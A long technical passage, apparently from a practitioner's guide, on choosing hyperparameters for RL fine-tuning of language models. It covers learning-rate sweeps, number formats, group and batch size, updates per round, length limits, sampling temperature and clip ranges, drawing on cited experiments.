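Raising the learning rate makes up for the lost speed, but the model drifts further from the reference model. In Nazemi and colleagues' experiments, a BF16 run at 2e-6 gained reward about as fast as an FP16 run at 1e-6, but at high rewards it had drifted about 1.5 times as far. Stochastic rounding matched FP16's speed and avoided most of this extra drift. It rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average equal to the master weight. Gao and Gao compared a similar fix with ordinary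 rounding in 25 pairs of runs. The fix did better in 18 pairs and worse in one, with an average gain of 6.1 points. Both groups used verifiable rewards, and both found that applying the new rounding only to the weights that generate answers is not enough. When they did so, the reward in Nazemi and colleagues' runs levelled off well below FP16's, and several of Gao and Gao's runs collapsed.

Switching number formats or rounding methods calls for a new learning-rate test. A rate tuned with ordinary BF16 rounding may be partly compensating for lost updates and could be too high after the switch. In supervised fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues found that stochastic rounding lowered the best rate to its FP32 level.

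The problem is worse if the master weights are also in BF16, because small updates then disappear instead of accumulating. At a learning rate of 1e-6, a full-sized step could change only weights smaller than about 0.0005, one-fiftieth of the median in Nazemi and colleagues' model. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) found that, in pretraining, stochastic rounding brought BF16 master weights close to FP32 performance. The format of the optimizer's master weights is worth checking before any sweep.

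### A procedure for the sweep

1. Fix the optimizer, number format, batch size and number of updates per round. Changing the batch size later changes the best rate; Thinking Machines' *RL Hyperparameters*, a guide from an AI company, suggests scaling the rate with its square root.
2. Test five rates, each twice the one before. For full training with GRPO and a verifiable reward, 5e-7 to 8e-6 covers most of the values above. For PPO with a learned reward and a policy of about a billion parameters, 1e-6 to 1.6e-5 is a better range. Adapters such as LoRA need higher rates, and Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 402*, written for a service that trains them, suggests starting at 1e-5. If the best rate is at the edge of the grid, extend the grid.
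3. Run all five for a quarter of the planned length and discard any that collapse. Record held-out quality, KL divergence, entropy, gradient norm and answer length. With a learned reward, use human ratings or a judge other than the training reward model.
4. Train the best surviving rate and the next lower one to full length, with three new seeds each. If the lower rate wins, test the one below it as well.
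5. Compare the average of the last few checkpoints instead of the best one. If the two rates are within the noise, keep the lower.

The full-length runs matter because short trials favour high rates. In the arithmetic sweep, the run at 3e-5 reached 47.8% by step 30, higher than the run at 3e-6 ever got, but by step 80 it was 8 points behind that run. The constant-rate run in *Structure Over Scale* appeared stable for 200 steps and then collapsed, so a 200-step trial would have missed the problem.

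The five short trials and six full runs together use as much compute as 7.25 full runs. At 573 GPU-hours per run, as in the earlier PPO example, that is about 4,200 GPU-hours.

Refining the grid further is rarely worth the compute. If doubling the best rate lowers the score by 3.4 points, as in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, and the drop grows with the square of the distance from the best rate on a logarithmic scale, then a rate that is off by a factor of √2 lowers the score by about 0.85 points. Detecting that difference takes five or six runs per rate even when the standard deviation between runs is only 0.5 points, and about 22 when it is 1 point.

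## Choosing batch size, group size and the number of updates

The best learning rate depends on the batch size, and a larger batch leaves fewer updates for the same amount of sampling. If training uses each rollout once, the budget splits into three factors:

$$K = P \times G \times M$$

The total number of rollouts is K = P × G × M, where P is the number of prompts per update, G is the group size and M is the number of updates. With 32 prompts per update, about a million rollouts (2²⁰) are enough for 4,096 updates at a group size of 8, but only 64 at a group size of 512.

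### What each factor buys

More updates let the policy learn from answers that earlier updates have improved. More prompts per batch make each update depend less on which problems were sampled. A larger group gives a more precise average to compare each answer with and a better chance of including a rare correct answer.

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derived how prompts and answers reduce the error of GRPO's gradient. The mean squared distance between the estimated gradient and the true one behaves like

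$$\frac{c_1}{P} + \frac{c_2}{PG} + \frac{c_3}{PG^2}$$

The constant c₁ measures how much the gradient differs between prompts, c₂ measures the randomness of the answers, and c₃ measures the error from using the group's average score instead of the policy's true expected score. If the total number of rollouts, PG, is fixed, a larger group leaves fewer prompts, which increases the c₁ term, but it reduces the c₃ term. The sum is smallest at G = √(c₃/c₁). This value doesn't depend on the total number of rollouts, so the theory predicts one best group size for a given model and dataset.

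Their experiments, which used verifiable rewards, are too noisy to confirm this. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic and 1,024 rollouts per update, a group size of 32 did best from update 300 onwards, but most differences were not statistically significant over five runs. With a 7-billion-parameter model on harder mathematics, the best group size was 64 at 1,024 and 2,048 rollouts per update and 128 at 4,096, but each of those results comes from one run. At 1,024 rollouts, groups of 4, 8 and 16 scored 76.8%, 74.9% and 77.5%, and the dip at 8 is probably chance.

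### Groups that carry no signal

With a pass-or-fail reward, GRPO learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, all G answers are correct with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance that the group contains both kinds is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

If the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, the probability that a group of 8 answers includes both correct and incorrect ones is 1 − 0.1⁸ − 0.9⁸ = 0.57. With 16 answers, it is 0.81.

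| Success rate p | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.81 | above 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.99 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

The formula needs the success rate of each problem, not the average over the dataset. If the policy always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, the average is 0.5 but no group provides a training signal.

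A larger group is more likely to be informative, but the same number of rollouts yields more informative groups when split into smaller groups across more prompts. At p = 0.1, sixteen answers to one problem produce 0.81 informative groups on average, while eight answers to each of two such problems produce 1.14. The expected number of correct answers is 1.6 in both cases. Larger groups also give a rare success more weight, because GRPO's normalization gives a lone correct answer an advantage of √(G − 1), which is 2.6 in a group of 8 and 3.9 in a group of 16.

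Filtering is another remedy. DAPO keeps drawing prompts until the batch holds only informative groups, which multiplies the number of rollouts by the inverse of the share of groups that are informative, or 1.8 at p = 0.1 and G = 8. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (Nomand, Voss and colleagues, 2026) compared this filter with cheaper alternatives on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with an exact check. The filter raised the average over five mathematics tests from 46.5 to 54.0 but used 0.63 million rollouts instead of 0.15 million. Selecting prompts by predicted difficulty scored 53.1 with no extra rollouts. It may therefore be worth choosing better prompts before increasing the group size.

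Small sweeps show modest gains from increasing group size alone. In *Search-E1* (2026), which trained a 3-billion-parameter search agent, cutting the group from 5 answers to 3 lowered the score by 0.9 points, while raising it from 5 to 8 added 0.1 points and used 46% more compute. In *C-GRPO* (2026), accuracy on school arithmetic rose from 52.8% with 8 answers to 54.8% with 32 and 55.3% with 128. That paper treats gaps of 4 points as comparable to the standard error of a single run, so the whole 2.5-point rise could be noise.

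With a learned reward model, ties are so rare that even a group of two produces nonzero advantages, so larger groups aren't needed for that purpose. A larger group still makes the average more precise, but the benefit soon becomes small. Before normalization, noise in the other answers' average adds about 14% to the variance of an advantage at G = 8 and 7% at G = 16. A larger group doesn't correct the reward model's errors in individual scores, and it can even amplify them. If one answer gets an undeserved high score and the rest score about the same, its advantage is close to √(G − 1), which increases with group size, just as it does for a rare correct answer under an exact check.

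### How the best group size changes with the budget

In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 H200-hours to study how to divide a fixed number of rollouts among prompts, answers per prompt and updates. They trained models with GRPO on mathematics problems, using a pass-or-fail check as the reward. Most runs used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and others used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct to test whether the trends carried over.

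The sweep covered 32 to 1,024 prompts per update and group sizes from 8 to 2,048, with at most 65,536 rollouts per update on easy problems and 16,384 on hard ones. The starting model solved the easy problems in 30% to 60% of attempts and the hard ones at most once in 16. (The easy runs also had KL and entropy terms, which destabilized training on the hard set.)

For each group size, Cheng and colleagues fitted a curve of held-out accuracy against rollouts spent, then picked the highest curve at each budget. Small groups improved quickly but levelled off early, and large groups eventually overtook them after a slower start, because large groups allowed fewer updates for the same number of rollouts but kept improving. The best group size rose with the budget. On the easy set with 32 prompts per update, the best size stopped rising at 512, and groups of up to 2,048 did no better.

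On the hard set, the best group size levelled off earlier, and groups of 512 ended with lower accuracy. This is surprising, because hard problems need many attempts to produce a correct answer. Cheng and colleagues explain that large groups use much of the budget on problems that remain unsolved anyway, while smaller groups leave more updates for problems the policy can sometimes solve.

Larger groups also helped in different ways on easy and hard problems. On easy problems, getting all four sampled answers right required larger groups than getting at least one right. On hard problems, getting at least one right required the larger groups, so there they mainly helped the policy solve more of the problems at least occasionally.

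One explanation for the gains is interference, where an update that helps on one problem hurts on another. At equal compute, training with groups of 8 left some easy problems with success rates near zero, although the starting model had solved each of them at least 30% of the time. Groups of 128 produced more even progress.

The benefit of large groups doesn't seem to come from a more precise baseline. Cheng and colleagues sampled 256 answers per prompt to compute the advantages but trained on a random 64 of them. This worked about as well as using groups of 64, and worse than training on all 256. They attribute the benefit of large groups to broader exploration, but training on all 256 also averaged the gradient over four times as many answers, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

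The number of prompts per update mattered less than the group size. Changing it moved held-out accuracy by 1.9% on the easy set and 2.2% on the hard set, compared with 9.2% and 3.1% for group size. Cheng and colleagues recommend tuning the group size, using the smallest number of prompts that trains stably, and putting the rest of the budget into updates. If hardware fixes the total number of rollouts per update, the easy-set results suggest using more prompts in a short run and more answers per prompt in a long one. The hard set showed no consistent pattern.

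The trend is a better guide than the specific group size of 512, which did not hold in every setting. With only 500 training problems instead of 6,000, the best group size levelled off at 256, and groups of 512 led to overfitting. On easy problems, held-out accuracy for the other two models levelled off or fell at a group size of 128.

### Scaling the learning rate with the batch

A comparison of batch sizes is fair only if the learning rate suits each of them. Cheng and colleagues found that a rate of 1e-6 worked well at 1,024 rollouts per update (128 prompts with 8 answers each). They then tried three rules at 8,192 rollouts. A constant rate learned more slowly, and raising the rate in proportion to the batch, to 8e-6, made training unstable. The best rule was

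$$\eta(B) = \eta_0 \sqrt{\frac{B}{B_0}}$$

where B is the number of rollouts per update and η₀ is the rate that worked at B₀. From 1,024 to 8,192 rollouts, the rate grows by √8, from 1 millionth to 2.8 millionths.

The square root follows from how Adam scales noisy gradients. Averaging over B rollouts shrinks the noise in proportion to 1/√B. Adam divides by the gradient's typical size, which is mostly noise, so the useful part of each step grows with √B. For a fixed total number of rollouts, the number of updates is proportional to 1/B, so the total useful movement is proportional to η√B/B, or η/√B, where η is the learning rate. The random part of each step has a size of about η, and its total over those updates is also proportional to η/√B. If η grows with √B, both totals stay the same.

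This argument holds only while noise dominates the gradient. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, measured where it breaks down. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model with GRPO on mathematics problems, with 8 answers per prompt and one update per round of sampling. The table shows what training at each batch size required to reach about 77% on AIME problems on the same hardware. The rollout figures exclude groups whose answers all got the same score.

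| Prompts per update | Learning rate (millionths) | Rollouts | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.71 | 102,000 | 13.6 |
| 128 | 1 | 123,000 | 11.9 |
| 256 | 1.41 | 123,000 | 9.5 |
| 512 | 2 | 123,000 | 8.8 |
| 1,024 | 2.83 | 123,000 | 8.4 |
| 2,048 | 4 | 197,000 | 14.7 |
| 4,096 | 5.66 | 197,000 | 14.0 |
| 256, rate not scaled | 1 | 205,000 | 16.9 |

Increasing the batch size up to 1,024 prompts, or 8,192 rollouts, required no more data and shortened training because generation used the GPUs better. The rollout totals were identical, but they are approximate because evaluations in the larger-batch runs were tens of thousands of rollouts apart. But doubling the batch from 128 to 256 prompts without changing the learning rate took 67% more rollouts and 42% more time.

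The rule depends on the total number of rollouts, not the number of prompts. Runs with 128 prompts and 8 answers per prompt learned at about the same pace as runs with 64 prompts and 16 answers per prompt. In PPO runs on mathematics, science and logic problems, with one answer per prompt, the rule worked from 256 to 2,048 rollouts but not at 4,096. The limit therefore needs measuring for each setup.

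This limit also affects how to interpret the best group size that Cheng and colleagues found. With 32 prompts, a group size of 512 makes 16,384 rollouts per update, the batch size at which the rule failed for Li and colleagues. Cheng and colleagues kept using the rule up to 65,536 rollouts, where it gives a learning rate of 8e-6. The levelling-off at 512 may be partly due to too large a total batch or a poorly chosen learning rate. Neither study trained on human preferences, but the rule's derivation doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so the square root is still a reasonable first guess with a learned reward.

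### Batch size in long runs

The run with 1,024 prompts per update reached its target in 15 updates, so it gives little evidence about the final performance of long training. Khatri and colleagues' runs, which used verifiable rewards, provide better evidence. Their standard run used 48 prompts with 16 answers each, and their runs with other group sizes kept the same total of 768 rollouts.

| Change from the standard run | Fitted asymptote | GPU-hours to half the gain |
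|---|---|---|
| none | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| 512 rollouts per update | 0.605 | 2,818 |
| 2,048 rollouts per update | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| group size 8 | 0.585 | 2,542 |
| group size 24 | 0.590 | 3,054 |
| group size 32 | 0.595 | 2,936 |

Khatri and colleagues describe the largest batch as 2,048 prompts in one place, but they also call it about 2.5 times the standard size, so 2,048 must be the number of rollouts.

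Batches of 512 and 768 did equally well, within the 0.02 margin of error. The 2,048 batch reached a higher pass rate but took about four times as long to make half its gain. If both runs start from a pass rate between 0.2 and 0.4, the fitted curves for 768 and 2,048 cross only after roughly 30,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, so someone comparing short runs would choose the smaller batch. The learning rate may explain part of the slow start, since the settings list a single value of 5e-7 and the square-root rule would raise it to 8.2e-7 for the larger batch. With small batches, scores on separate tests also stopped improving while accuracy on held-out training problems was still rising.

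Group size made little difference at a fixed total. The gap between the results for 8 and 16 answers is slightly above the margin of error, but the results for 24 and 32 answers fall between those two, so there is no trend.

This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, who found group size the most important factor. Most of the disagreement comes from what each study held constant. Khatri and colleagues kept the total at 768 rollouts, so more answers per prompt meant fewer prompts. In their main comparison, Cheng and colleagues kept the number of prompts at 32, so larger groups also meant larger batches. Both studies are then consistent with the view that training with larger batches improves performance slowly at first but reaches a higher final level. Cheng and colleagues also ran comparisons with a fixed total, but used 4,096 to 16,384 rollouts, and Khatri and colleagues suggest that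 group size might matter more above about 2,000.

The two studies may still disagree about the number of prompts. If the 2,048 batch kept 16 answers per prompt, the gain of 0.035 came from going from 48 prompts to 128, and it is larger than Cheng and colleagues' results suggest. The run with the 2,048 batch had a training set of about 53,000 problems rather than 5,000 or 6,000, which could explain the difference, but neither study tested this.

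For a first run with verifiable rewards, 512 to 1,024 rollouts per update with 8 to 16 answers per prompt is a sound choice. If accuracy levels off while plenty of compute remains, increasing the group size and rescaling the learning rate is a better use of that compute than running more updates at the old size. These studies provide no evidence for using more than 16 answers per prompt with a learned reward.

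### Several updates from the same rollouts

DAPO splits each round's rollouts across 16 updates, so each rollout is used once, but the later updates use answers sampled before the earlier updates changed the policy. OpenAI's 2020 summarization runs instead made several passes over all their rollouts, which gave more updates from the same amount of sampling.

Repeated passes save more time per update when generation takes a larger share of the round. If generation takes 80% of the time and training takes 20%, a second pass lengthens the round by 20% and doubles the updates, so the time per update falls by 40%. If generation takes only 40%, the time per update falls by 20%. Splitting a large round into several updates also saves time, because the system generates more answers at once and switches less often between generation and training.

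Stale answers eventually cancel these savings. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) compared 4, 8 and 16 updates per round on an 8-billion-parameter model, with 1,600 updates in each run. Going from 4 to 16 updates per round lowered average accuracy for every algorithm tested.

In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) made many more updates per round (1,024) while training on mathematics with verifiable rewards. With the usual clip range, more and more tokens had importance ratios outside the bounds, and accuracy levelled off early. With a much wider range, the policy learned quickly at first and then collapsed.

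They traced the collapse to wrong answers. Repeated updates on the same wrong answer can make one of its tokens extremely unlikely, so the current policy would almost never write the text that follows. GRPO still trains on that text because it uses each later token's own ratio, which doesn't account for how improbable the preceding tokens have become. Removing only the extremely unlikely tokens from training didn't prevent the collapse, but removing the tokens after them did.

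Tian and colleagues therefore drop a wrong answer once the ratio for any of its tokens falls below a tiny threshold, such as 0.0001. With this rule and the wider clip range, four rounds of 1,024 updates matched or beat standard GRPO on four of five models and cut training time by a factor of 1.5 on average. Standard GRPO used 1,024 rounds for the same 4,096 updates. The result doesn't justify raising the number of updates per round in a pipeline without these changes.

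Another way to save time is to run generation and training in parallel. Khatri and colleagues sent new weights to the generating machines after every update, even in the middle of an answer, and let training run at most a fixed number of updates ahead. Limits of 4 and 8 updates worked equally well. This reached about the same asymptote as alternating between generation and training, with less compute.

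With alternating phases and a verifiable reward, up to four updates per round is a cautious start, and more are worth testing only if generation takes most of the time. InstructGPT and Llama 2 used eight updates per round, which shows that a higher value can work with learned rewards, but not that it is best. If the share of clipped tokens rises within each round, that suggests the rollouts have become too old. The learning rate also needs to be checked again when the number of updates per round changes, because Cheng and colleagues and Li and colleagues tested the square-root rule with fresh rollouts for every update.

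## Choosing rollout length and sampling temperature

Batch and group size determine how many answers an update learns from. The maximum length and the sampling temperature shape the answers themselves.

### What the length limit does

Raising the length limit slows sampling, because a round usually lasts until its longest answer ends. Lowering it leaves more answers unfinished, and an automatic check normally marks these wrong because it finds no final answer. Suppose four of eight answers are correct, two are wrong and two hit the limit. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so every token of the unfinished answers gets an advantage of −1, even if the reasoning was sound. If the loss averages over tokens, as DAPO's does, an unfinished answer of 16,000 tokens also has four times the weight of a finished one of 4,000.

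| Treatment of a cut-off answer | Effect |
|---|---|
| Count it as wrong | encourages shorter answers, but also punishes sound reasoning |
| Mask it (leave it out of the loss) | removes the unfair penalty, but nothing discourages endless answers |
| Soft penalty | lowers the score gradually as an answer approaches the limit |
| Forced interruption | inserts a phrase that ends the reasoning, so the policy gives an answer that can be scored |

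### When a higher limit pays off

Khatri and colleagues trained with verifiable rewards at limits of 14,000 and 32,000 tokens. The 32,000-token run has the higher fitted asymptote (0.645 against 0.610), but it needed 11,272 GPU-hours to make half its gain, more than four times as many as the 14,000-token run. If both runs start from a pass rate between 0.2 and 0.4, the fitted curves cross after about 28,000 to 40,000 GPU-hours, so the lower limit gives the better model with less compute than that. The difference in asymptotes exceeds the 0.02 margin of error, but it comes from one run per limit.

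Models trained with different length limits need to be compared at the same evaluation limit, because allowing more tokens at test time can by itself raise scores. When Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) raised the evaluation limit for a 7-billion-parameter model from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, its AIME 2024 score rose from 70.2 to 72.4 with no further training.

Some answers don't finish at any practical limit. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that doubling the evaluation limit to 64,000 tokens barely changed how many answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached the limit. Even with the higher limit, accuracy fell once answers became too long on average. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two successful runs whose answers stayed well below their limits. Light-R1's answers settled at about 9,000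 tokens with a limit of 24,000, and DAPO's settled at about 5,000 with a length penalty that started after 16,000.

### Truncation as a warning sign

Khatri and colleagues found that instability was often linked to truncation, the share of answers that hit the token limit. With 768 rollouts per update, truncation of 10% to 15% typically destabilized training, and performance did not recover without intervention. ScaleRL's 8-billion-parameter runs kept truncation below 5% for more than 90% of training. With the 32,000-token limit, truncation briefly reached 4% and then fell below 2%.

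Runs with 2,048 rollouts per update remained stable with nearly 7% of answers truncated, which Khatri and colleagues attribute to the large number of usable answers left. But a smaller batch probably doesn't fully explain the failures, because removing 15% of 768 rollouts still leaves about 650, and ScaleRL trained well with 512. Rising truncation may instead be an early sign that the policy is losing the ability to finish its answers.

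A high truncation rate at the start of training is less worrying if it soon falls. In *PAEC* (2026), which also used verifiable rewards, the length limit cut off about a tenth of the answers at first, but the rate dropped quickly and stayed low as the policy adapted to the limit.

### Scoring the answers that run over

DAPO tried both masking and a soft penalty. Its penalty for an answer of |y| tokens is

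$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le 16{,}384 \\ -\dfrac{|y| - 16{,}384}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384 < |y| \le 20{,}480 \\ -1 & |y| > 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore scores 0.5 instead of 1. *DAPO* added its changes one at a time. Masking raised plain GRPO's AIME 2024 score from 30 to 36, and the soft penalty later raised it from 38 to 41.

Khatri and colleagues used forced interruptions instead. At a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens, the system inserted a phrase to tell the policy that time was up, leaving it about 2,000 tokens for its solution. Over 16,000 GPU-hours of training, replacing the interruptions with a DAPO-style penalty on long correct answers did not improve results.

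The value of masking depends on how many answers the limit cuts off. Liu and colleagues compared masking unfinished answers with giving them a negative reward at four limits, using mathematics problems with an exact check. At 8,000 tokens, about 30% of answers initially exceeded the limit, and masking clearly helped. The benefit shrank at 16,000 and disappeared at 24,000. At 32,000, the negative reward did better on all four tests, scoring 71.4 against 70.2 on AIME 2024 and 48.0 against 45.1 on a version of LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The AIME gap is close to the evaluation noise, but the programming gap is larger.

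The penalized model also remained ahead when both could use 64,000 tokens. This conflicts with the model card *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*, which reports that masking helped a model trained at 32,000 tokens work at 64,000. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that masking during an early stage with a short token limit gave no benefit later. They penalized unfinished answers throughout, which also made the policy use fewer tokens.

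Masking only some of the cut-off answers is a compromise. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, trained models to write code and scored them with unit tests. When they masked every cut-off answer, performance rose quickly and then fell. Performance was higher and more stable when they masked a random share of the cut-off answers, excluding repetitive ones. Masking 30% made answers lengthen about as fast as masking all of them.

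*Anti-Length Shift* (2026) truncates answers that are unusually long for their group, but only when every answer in the group is correct. These groups would otherwise provide no learning signal. Answers to harder problems keep their full length.

### Raising the limit in stages

A staged schedule starts with a low limit and raises it as training progresses. Luo, Tan and colleagues trained DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, with a limit of 8,000 tokens until step 1,040, 16,000 until step 1,520 and 24,000 after that. Its AIME 2024 score reached 33%, 38% and 43% in the three stages. Training took 3,800 A100 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated minimum of 70,000 to replicate DeepSeek-R1's training directly at that size.

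That 18-fold saving overstates the effect of staging, because the estimate assumes about 8,000 steps as well as a limit of at least 32,000 tokens. The score gains aren't due to the limit alone, because the group size also doubled from 8 to 16 when the limit rose to 16,000, according to the model card *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*. The card gives a first-stage starting score of 22.9%, while Luo and colleagues report 28.8% for the same model. If the short limit caused that difference, part of the first stage's gain came from learning to finish within it.

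Liu et al. tested whether the short first stage was necessary. That stage lowered their model's AIME 2025 score from 48.4 to 44.6 and shortened its average answer from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000. But after a second stage at 16,000 tokens, the score rose to 56.7, compared with 51.8 for a run that skipped the first stage. Extending the first stage from 1,200 steps to 2,300 brought no added benefit. He et al. likewise found that staging saved compute early on without limiting later improvement.

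Li and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about short limits. In their programming runs, a low initial limit reduced the length and variety of answers, and raising it later did little to reverse this. The lower the limit and the longer it lasted, the greater the harm. The starting models may explain the disagreement. Liu and colleagues began with a model that had learned long reasoning from a much larger one and could be more concise, while the answers in Li and colleagues' runs needed to get longer. A short first stage is therefore safest when the starting model is wordy, and it shouldn't last longer than the model needs to adapt.

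### When a reward model prefers long answers

With a learned reward, answers may grow because the reward model favours length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured this in PPO runs with 7-billion-parameter models. It grouped answers by length into 20-token ranges and compared scores before and after training within each group. Any improvement within a group can't come from answers shifting to longer groups.

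They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The win rates below are against the starting model, with language models used as judges in place of humans.

| Dataset | Average tokens before and after PPO | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
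| Stack (technical questions) | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (dialogue) | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The judges may also favour length, but that doesn't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons, although these answers were longer than those from length-only training. Length-only training worked less well without a KL penalty, perhaps because the penalty had prevented the policy from padding its answers with repetition.

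The KL coefficient and batch size mattered most for stable convergence. Tripling the KL coefficient to 0.12 cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 120, but the shorter answers won only 45% of comparisons with those from the standard run. Penalizing length and leaving long answers out of the updates each worked on only one of the three datasets. On the others, the reward stopped rising.

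Changing the preference data was more promising, though unreliable. On Stack, Singhal and colleagues balanced the data so that longer answers were no longer preferred more often. PPO then produced answers of 148 tokens that beat answers from the standard run 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the same change left the reward model barely better than chance.

A length limit doesn't remove this bias, because a reward model also scores unfinished text. Training on WebGPT cut answers off at 156 tokens. The finished policy averaged 230 tokens when the test allowed 256, so many of its later training answers probably hit the limit. Deducting points for unfinished answers, as Tulu 3 does with a 10-point penalty, prevents the policy from benefiting from them.

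Before training, it is worth checking how the reward model's score correlates with length across several answers to the same prompt. Singhal and colleagues found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 for reward models trained on helpfulness, but about −0.3 for one trained on harmlessness, and PPO against that model did not lengthen answers. These results come from small reward models from 2023, so newer ones need their own test.

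### What temperature changes

A language model gives every possible next token v a raw score z_v. The temperature τ divides these scores before they become probabilities, as the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) sets out:

$$p_v = \frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/\tau)}$$

Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at τ = 1. Lowering τ to 0.6 changes them to 0.91 and 0.09, and entropy falls from 0.50 to 0.30. If τ is 1.2 instead, they become 0.76 and 0.24, and entropy rises to 0.55. Temperature changes the distribution at every token, so lowering it makes the answers in a group more alike and more likely to get the same score.

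The training software has to compute token probabilities at the same temperature the sampler uses. If the policy samples the less likely token at temperature 0.6 but training computes its probability at temperature 1, the importance ratio is 0.20/0.09, or about 2.2, before any update, which is far outside the usual clip range.

Liu and colleagues compared three training temperatures in their 16,000-token stage, with an exact check as the reward. They tested all three models at a temperature of 0.6.

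| Training temperature | Entropy during training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | starts at 0.15, stays below 0.2 | 64.6 | 52.4 | 50.1 |
| 0.85 | rises from 0.26 to 0.38 | 67.6 | 56.8 | 52.1 |
| 1.0 | falls from 0.40 to 0.22 | 65.3 | 56.7 | 51.6 |

The lowest temperature did worst on all three tests. The difference between 0.85 and 1.0 was small except on AIME 2024. Liu and colleagues recommend a temperature that keeps entropy, measured at that temperature, near 0.3.

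Low training temperatures also had drawbacks in other comparisons with verifiable rewards. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) tested 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 on programming tasks with an 8-billion-parameter model. Higher temperatures gave better results but could make entropy grow out of control. In experiments by He and colleagues, sampling at 1.0 lowered accuracy early in training but led to larger gains later. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) compared temperatures early and late in a long run and concluded that low ones can limit exploration, especially early.

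The best sampling temperature depends on the model. Li and colleagues found that training at 0.6 could fail, while the newer Qwen3 models stayed stable even at 1.8. They recommend choosing the temperature by the variety of the answers, measured as the share of four-token sequences that are unique across eight answers to a prompt. If variety starts too low, it keeps falling and training fails.

Entropy and variety help avoid extremes, but they don't reliably identify the best run. Khatri and colleagues' runs with 768 and 2,048 rollouts per update had nearly the same entropy at each step, although the larger batch performed much better.

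Changing the temperature during a run is less well tested. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a low-temperature stage followed by a high-temperature one beat a constant high temperature, but continuous changes could permanently alter the variety of answers. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) trains the policy to set its own temperature and reports better reasoning than with fixed or scheduled values. *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (2025) samples each prompt at several temperatures, because the ranking of temperatures can reverse during training. This also makes a short trial weak evidence for any one value. A constant temperature makes a first run easier to interpret.

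### A procedure for setting both

1. Start with a temperature of 1.0 and use it in both sampling and training. With a verifiable reward, measure entropy and the variety of answers, and compare 0.8 and 1.2 if either looks extreme. With a learned reward, be more cautious about going above 1.0, since unusual text may exploit the reward model's errors.
2. Sample eight answers to each of a few hundred training prompts at that temperature, with a limit at least twice the one you expect to use. Record the lengths of finished answers and the share that never finish.
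3. Choose a limit that cuts off less than 5% of all answers. If 97% finish and 14,000 tokens covers 98% of those, about 5% will hit a limit of 14,000. Leave more room if you expect reasoning to grow. For a deliberately short first stage, accept a higher rate at the start and mask some or all of the unfinished answers.
4. Plot truncation alongside held-out quality. A rate that starts high and falls is acceptable. If it climbs past 5%, read the unfinished answers, and intervene before it reaches 10%.
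5. When held-out quality levels off, let the policy continue a sample of its unfinished answers to twice the limit. If many now reach a correct answer, raise the limit. If most are still running or repeating themselves, a higher limit will mainly add cost, and a soft penalty or forced interruption is a better choice.
6. Keep the batch and group size fixed when you raise the limit, and compare the new stage with a continued run at the old one, testing both at the same length.

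## Choosing the clip range

The sampling temperature sets how varied the policy's answers are when a round begins. The clip range influences how much of that variety remains after the round's updates, because it determines which tokens still contribute to the gradient once their probabilities have moved. The language-model experiments in this section used verifiable rewards, except for one set that used random rewards.

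### Four cases

The two bounds are separate settings, ε_low and ε_high, and the range runs from 1 − ε_low to 1 + ε_high. Some papers give the bounds themselves, such as 0.8 and 1.2, so "raising the lower threshold" can mean making ε_low smaller. While a token is inside the range, its contribution to the gradient is

$$\rho_t \, A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where the last factor is the direction in which the weights must move to make the token more likely. Outside the range, the effect depends on the sign of the advantage.

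| Advantage | Importance ratio | What the token's gradient does |
|---|---|---|
| positive | above 1 + ε_high | nothing, since the token has already risen enough |
| positive | anywhere lower | raises the token's probability |
| negative | below 1 − ε_low | nothing, since the token has already fallen enough |
| negative | anywhere higher | lowers the probability, more strongly at higher ratios |

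The upper bound therefore acts only on tokens with a positive advantage, and the lower bound only on tokens with a negative one.

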